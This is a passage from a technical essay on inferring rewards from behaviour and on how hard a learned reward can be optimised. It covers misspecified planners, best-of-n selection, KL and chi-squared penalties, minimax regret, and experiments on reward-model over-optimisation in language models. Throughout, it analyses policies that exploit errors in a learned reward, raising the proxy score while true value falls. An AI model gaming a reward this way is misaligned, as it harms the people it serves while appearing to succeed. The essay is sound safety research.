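The last row of the tea table shows that more data can make things worse. Steinhardt and Evans warn about this in reward inference generally. With the wrong planner, more data move the estimate closer to the reward that makes the wrong planner fit best, and the observer becomes more confident in it. Suppose the observer of task A knows the value of the later stage but wrongly assumes full patience. These are the approximate 95% intervals for the cost of working, which is really 1.5, if the share of choices to work matches its true probability:

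| Choices observed | Interval for the cost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 to 3.98 |
| 100 | 2.32 to 3.12 |
| 10,000 | 2.68 to 2.76 |

The true cost is inside the interval only when the observer has very little data.

Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that the model is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong for some minor reason predicts 98%, so selecting for predictive accuracy would favor the first model. Accuracy depends less on getting the goal right as the plan gets longer.

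### Fragile in theory, milder in tests

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between parameters, which may have little to do with regret, and for assuming that only one reward fits the data. Both criticisms are fair for reward functions in general, but they matter less for the position of a landing pad, where the parameter has a clear meaning and a small error puts the pad only slightly off.

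The negative theorems cover every reward that fits, including ones few people would find plausible, like the reward with an extra 95 and −100. Skalse and Abate show that restricting the possible rewards can help. For example, the slippery-ground example can't arise if the reward depends only on the state and action. But the person's actual reward has to satisfy the restriction. They prove that a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit never, by itself, makes the inferred reward equivalent to the true one when the assumed planner wasn't already robust.

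The two groups of results are therefore compatible. On task A, an error of 0.01 in κ changes the cost by only 0.03 because the observer has set the rewards for not working and for declining the prize to 0. If those zeros are correct, a slightly wrong planner does little harm. A neural network that can assign a different reward to every transition has no such restrictions, so good results when only one number is unknown are weak evidence that such a network will be safe.

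An observer can roughly gauge the danger by repeating the inference with nearby planners. On task A, every κ between 0.5 and 0.9 leads to the same plan, working. For the prize worth 2, the best plan changes from working to not working once κ passes about 0.84. The observer would then know that the recommendation depends on κ, but this check covers only the biases the observer thinks to try.

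## How hard a learned reward can be optimised

An error in a learned reward can be harmless in one decision but harmful in another. If the observer of task A assumes a patience factor of 0.3 instead of the true 0.6, they infer a penalty of 0.59 for the work instead of 1.50, but the best plan stays the same. If an assistant using this inferred reward can also sign the person up for other jobs that require the same work, it will accept any job with a prize above 0.59. For a job with a prize of 1, the assistant expects the person to gain 0.41, but the person loses 0.50. After ten such jobs, the person has lost 5, while the assistant expected a gain of 4.1.

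The wrong patience factor led to a wrong cost, and the assistant caused regret by seeking out the jobs where this error mattered. The harm grows with the number of jobs the assistant can find. Over-optimisation means that a policy keeps improving under the learned reward while it gets worse under the true one.

### Accuracy on the demonstrators' own states

A learned reward can have a low average error on the recorded behaviour but a high average error on the behaviour of a policy that maximises it. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right except in one situation, where it is too high by 10, and the demonstrators are in that situation one time in 1,000. The average error on their behaviour is 0.01. A policy that maximises the learned reward may enter this situation and stay there, in which case the average error on its behaviour is close to 10.

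To see how the two averages are related, let d(s, a) be the share of time the demonstrators spend on each state and action, d′(s, a) the new policy's share, and e(s, a) the size of the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average of e under the new policy ≤ √(C · average of e² under the demonstrators),

where C is the demonstrators' average of (d′/d)². *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses such a coefficient to bound the error of reward models, and describes it as an amplification factor. In the example, the average squared error is 0.1 and C is 1,000, so the bound is √100 = 10, exactly the error that occurs. If the new policy goes anywhere the demonstrators never went, C is infinite and there is no bound.

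The policy that maximises the learned reward can do worse than the truly best policy only if the learned reward is too high for the policy it selects or too low for the best one. Its regret is therefore at most the sum of the learned reward's average errors under the two policies, so the data have to cover both.

In a small problem, a sufficiently accurate learned reward guarantees low regret. If the demonstrators spend at least a share m of their time on every state-action pair, C is at most 1/m, and the regret per step is at most 2√(average squared error / m). With m = 0.001, this bound guarantees regret below 0.1 only if the typical error is below about 0.0016. But if a bad policy can stay among states that the demonstrators hardly ever visit, a reward that is wrong only in those states can have a tiny average error and still make that policy optimal. This can happen with language models,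 because they can write so many different answers that nearly all are rare in any data set.

### Choosing the best of many options

Errors cause some regret even when they are spread evenly over the options. Suppose an assistant picks the option with the highest estimated value out of 1,000. Each estimate is the option's true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest estimate is about 4.6 on average, but the chosen option is worth only about 2.3 on average, because value and error have the same variance and so contribute equally to a high estimate on average. The best option is worth about 3.2 on average, so the expected regret is about 0.9.

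The assistant could correct for this by halving every estimate, but that wouldn't change the ranking or its choice. The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others. If an estimate's error has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the true value is on average only a tenth of the estimate. An estimate of 6 then implies an average true value of 0.6, which is less than the 2 implied by a reliable estimate of 4.

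Averaging more measurements helps when their errors are independent. With 100 separate estimates of each option, the option with the highest average would be worth 3.2, almost as much as the best. A systematic bias does not average out, because every estimate repeats it. It can also make the search favour worse options. Suppose there is more reason to hide faults in worse work, so the bias has a correlation of −0.8 with true value and a standard deviation of 2. Options with high estimates then tend to be worse than average.

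The table compares both cases with a third, in which the errors are independent but one option in 1,000 has a hidden flaw. A flawed option appears to be worth 8 but is worth −2.

| Options searched | Independent error: looks | Is | Bias: looks | Is | Rare flaw: looks | Is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | −1.1 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 | −1.4 | 6.7 | −0.4 |
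| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 6.5 | −2.2 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

In all three cases, a wider search selects an option with a higher learned reward. With independent errors, the option's true reward also rises. With the bias, its true reward falls from the start. With the rare flaw, its true reward rises until the search starts to find flawed options.

A bias that is the same for every option is harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and concludes that the harm depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours. A wrong assumption about the planner is therefore more dangerous than a small sample. The assistant that underestimated the cost of work made the same mistake about every job, and more observations of task A would not have corrected it.

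### Staying near the demonstrators' policy

The most common remedy is to penalise the new policy π for moving away from a base policy π₀, such as the demonstrators' own or a language model's before training. With r̂ for the learned reward, the system maximises

average r̂ under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and τ is the weight of the penalty. For a single choice, the best π multiplies each option's old probability by exp(r̂/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

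The divergence limits how much error the new policy can find. A result that Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that, for any positive number b,

average error under π ≤ (1/b) · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln(average of exp(b · error) under π₀)].

If the error is standard normal under the base policy, the best choice of b gives a limit of √(2 · KL) on the average error. For a policy with a KL divergence of 2 from the base policy, the learned reward can therefore overestimate the true reward by at most 2 on average.

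This guarantee requires the average of exp(b · error) to be finite for some b. This average is infinite for every b if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a huge error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy.

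For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1. A policy could follow the base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose something that the reward overrates by more than 10,000. Its average error would rise by at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.02. With normal errors, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 50. If true value is not heavy-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the policy is no better than the base policy. If losses are heavy-tailed too, the same theorem implies that a policy can do enormous harm at a tiny divergence.

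Kwa and colleagues also give a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. In this case, exp(r̂/τ) splits into one factor for true value and one for the error, so the policy reaches the same true value as it would with a perfect reward and the same τ, although it moves further from the base policy. If true value has no upper limit, the true value the policy reaches grows without limit as τ shrinks.

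The error must be independent of the true value. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal, and the error averages zero at every true value but occurs only for options worth between −1 and 1. Nearly all the highest estimates then belong to these mediocre options. Kwa and colleagues state that the true value of the option with the highest estimate tends to 0 as the search grows. The correct limit seems to be 1, because options near the top of the noisy range need less luck to reach a high estimate, but in either case further search stops helping.

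Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found no clear evidence of any. In one test, they searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. Since other researchers had observed over-optimisation in reward models, they suspect that errors depend on true value in practice.

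### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the base policy's states and actions. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in learned reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions is from the base policy's, and equals C − 1 in the earlier notation. The proof splits the learned reward into ρ times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. The square root is the most the remainder can gain from the change in policy.

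In the example with independent normal errors, ρ is 0.71. The next table compares the theorem's guarantee with the true gain from choosing the best of several options drawn from the base policy.

| Options searched | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 4.26 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 49.25 | −3.47 | 1.77 |

The guarantee is highest for four options and disappears beyond twelve. The true gain keeps rising only because the errors happen to be independent, and a correlation alone cannot show that they are. An assistant that relies on the correlation should therefore stop after comparing a few options.

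The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the learned reward. The divergence must measure differences in the states a policy reaches as well as in its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the learned reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

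| Policy in the diabetes simulation | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

These are median results at the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward. A designer who could not measure the true reward might choose a worse weight.

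For reward inference, the bigger difficulty is that nobody can calculate ρ from behaviour alone. In the mirror-image explanation of a person's choices, the inferred reward has a correlation of −1 with the true one. Staying close to the demonstrators still limits the damage, because no policy can lose more than √χ² standard deviations of true reward, whatever it maximises. It also limits the benefit, so a program that must stay close to the student's habits will only slightly reduce how often she misses deadlines.

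### Optimising for a whole set of rewards

An assistant can also keep every reward in the identified set and apply the two rules for acting on a range of costs to whole policies. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) compares the two rules. Let J(π, r) be the total reward of policy π under reward r.

- Worst-case value: choose π to maximise the lowest J(π, r) over the set.
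- Minimax regret: choose π to minimise the largest value of max_π′ J(π′, r) − J(π, r) over the set.

If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set. This guarantee holds however far the policy moves from the demonstrators', but it applies to the true reward only if that reward is in the set.

The set must also be bounded. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that otherwise the largest regret can be infinite for every policy, so minimising it does not help to choose one. This can happen on task A when a coin toss decides whether the person may claim the prize. Suppose κ is 1 and declining the prize has an unknown worth x. The rewards that fit the person's behaviour are then −2.72 − x for working and 3 + x for claiming. Leaving shocks aside, working under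 the new rule is worth −1.22 − x/2, and not working is worth 0.

| Assumed range of x | Value of working | Policy with the smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.72 to −0.72 | Don't work |
| −10 to 10 | −6.22 to 3.78 | Work 38% of the time |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Every policy has infinite maximum regret |

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same pattern for medical treatments and similar decisions. The best policy is deterministic when the sign of the effect is known and randomises when it isn't.

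Wang and colleagues apply minimax regret to language models. They assume that the true rewards of the possible answers to a question differ from the learned ones by at most δ in total. Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 1. Always giving the first answer risks a regret of 0.8, because the second might really be worth 1.8. Giving the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% reduces the largest possible regret to 0.48. Maximising worst-case value would mean giving each of these two answers half the time, even though the first has the higher learned reward.

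This method lets δ grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the learned reward is less reliable there. In their experiments, a version of it reached a peak of 1.43 on a separate reward model standing in for the true reward. Two standard training algorithms, GRPO and PPO, reached 1.27 and 1.20, and maximising worst-case value reached 0.79.

Other pessimistic methods lower the reward of unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee that requires the data to cover some good policy, but not every policy the system might try. The guarantee also requires that the model can represent the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a case in which the learned reward is exactly right in familiar directions and wrong only in unfamiliar ones. A misjudged bias causes errors in familiar situations too. An observer who ignores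 the student's guilt about resting gets her reward wrong on ordinary evenings, so a penalty for unfamiliarity would not correct the error.

### Asking for evidence where it matters

When the largest possible regret is too high, the assistant can ask for more evidence before it acts. Regan and Boutilier tested questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", which a person can answer by comparing an outcome with a gamble. Their method multiplies the uncertainty about each reward by how often that state and action are visited by either the current best policy or the policy against which it has the largest regret. The next question is about the reward with the largest product.

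In simulated problems with 50 unknown rewards, the method found a provably best policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It left 68% of the initial uncertainty about the rewards, because most of the rewards did not affect the choice of policy. Always asking about the most uncertain reward left 16% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a computer-allocation problem with 900 pairs of states and actions, the method asked about 12% of the pairs.

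These results assume truthful answers. A person with a false belief about the outcomes would give misleading answers, and the method would then rule out the true reward with high confidence.

With a large model, the designer must also choose which outputs people will judge. The main theorem of *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret by the learned reward's remaining error on those outputs and by how well they cover a path from the policy trained on the learned reward to the one trained on the true reward. Outputs from the old policy alone may not cover this path. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds.

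### Measurements in language models

To measure over-optimisation, researchers usually let a stronger "gold" model stand in for the true reward. In the classic experiment, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the divergence from the original policy and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. They model a language model's answers as options with independent, normally distributed values, and prove that

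true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the values, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling. Choosing the best of n answers has a divergence of about ln n − 1, so twice as much data justifies searching roughly twice as many answers.

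Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main experiment, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Because ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, the exact form is uncertain, but the returns to more data clearly diminish. With p = 1, the theoretical ceiling rises by only 37% over this 500-fold increase in data. The gold model also supplied the preference labels, so these experiments do not measure the effect of human bias.

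In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that other models judged. On a fixed test, judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had the lower peak Elo. Between their peak and the end of training, policies lost an average of 130 Elo points with a reasoning judge and 60 with a direct one. A policy with a 100-point Elo lead wins about 64% of head-to-head comparisons.

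In one case, a policy's score rose to 803 points and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained judge by the same stage. Training with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy on existing stories also produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3%, so selecting the judge by this accuracy would have led to a worse policy.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The gold judge was a model that answered directly, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained by a direct judge in 42 pairs, barely more than half.

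Written scoring criteria can fail in the same way as learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a model trained with such criteria to answer medical questions. Its score on a separate gold test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while its score on the training criteria kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

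Designers can use such curves to decide when to stop optimising only if they have a trustworthy gold score. If nobody can observe the true reward, the score available during training may keep rising throughout.

### How much optimisation each assumption allows

The safe amount of optimisation depends on what the observer can assume about the error:

| Assumption about the learned reward | Optimisation it permits |
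|---|---|
| Right up to scale and potential shaping, in an unchanged environment | Unlimited |
| Errors are light-tailed and independent of true value | Strong, though part of the apparent gain is false |
| The true reward lies in a known, bounded set | Strong, if the largest regret is acceptable |
| Correlated with the true reward on the demonstrators' behaviour | Mild |
| Accurate on average on the demonstrators' behaviour | Mild, and only where the demonstrators often went |
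| None about the planner | None with a useful guarantee |

A correct softmax model and unlimited data would justify the first row even with a wrong anchor action, but only until the environment changes. After it changes, the observer needs one of the other assumptions.

The second row may describe sampling error when the assumed planner is correct, but not a mistaken patience factor or a false belief, whose effects vary systematically with the size of an action's later reward. The third row is more promising for these errors because the observer can include every plausible bias in the set. If the best plan depends on which of those biases the person has, as it does for a job with a prize of 2, the assistant should ask before signing the person up.
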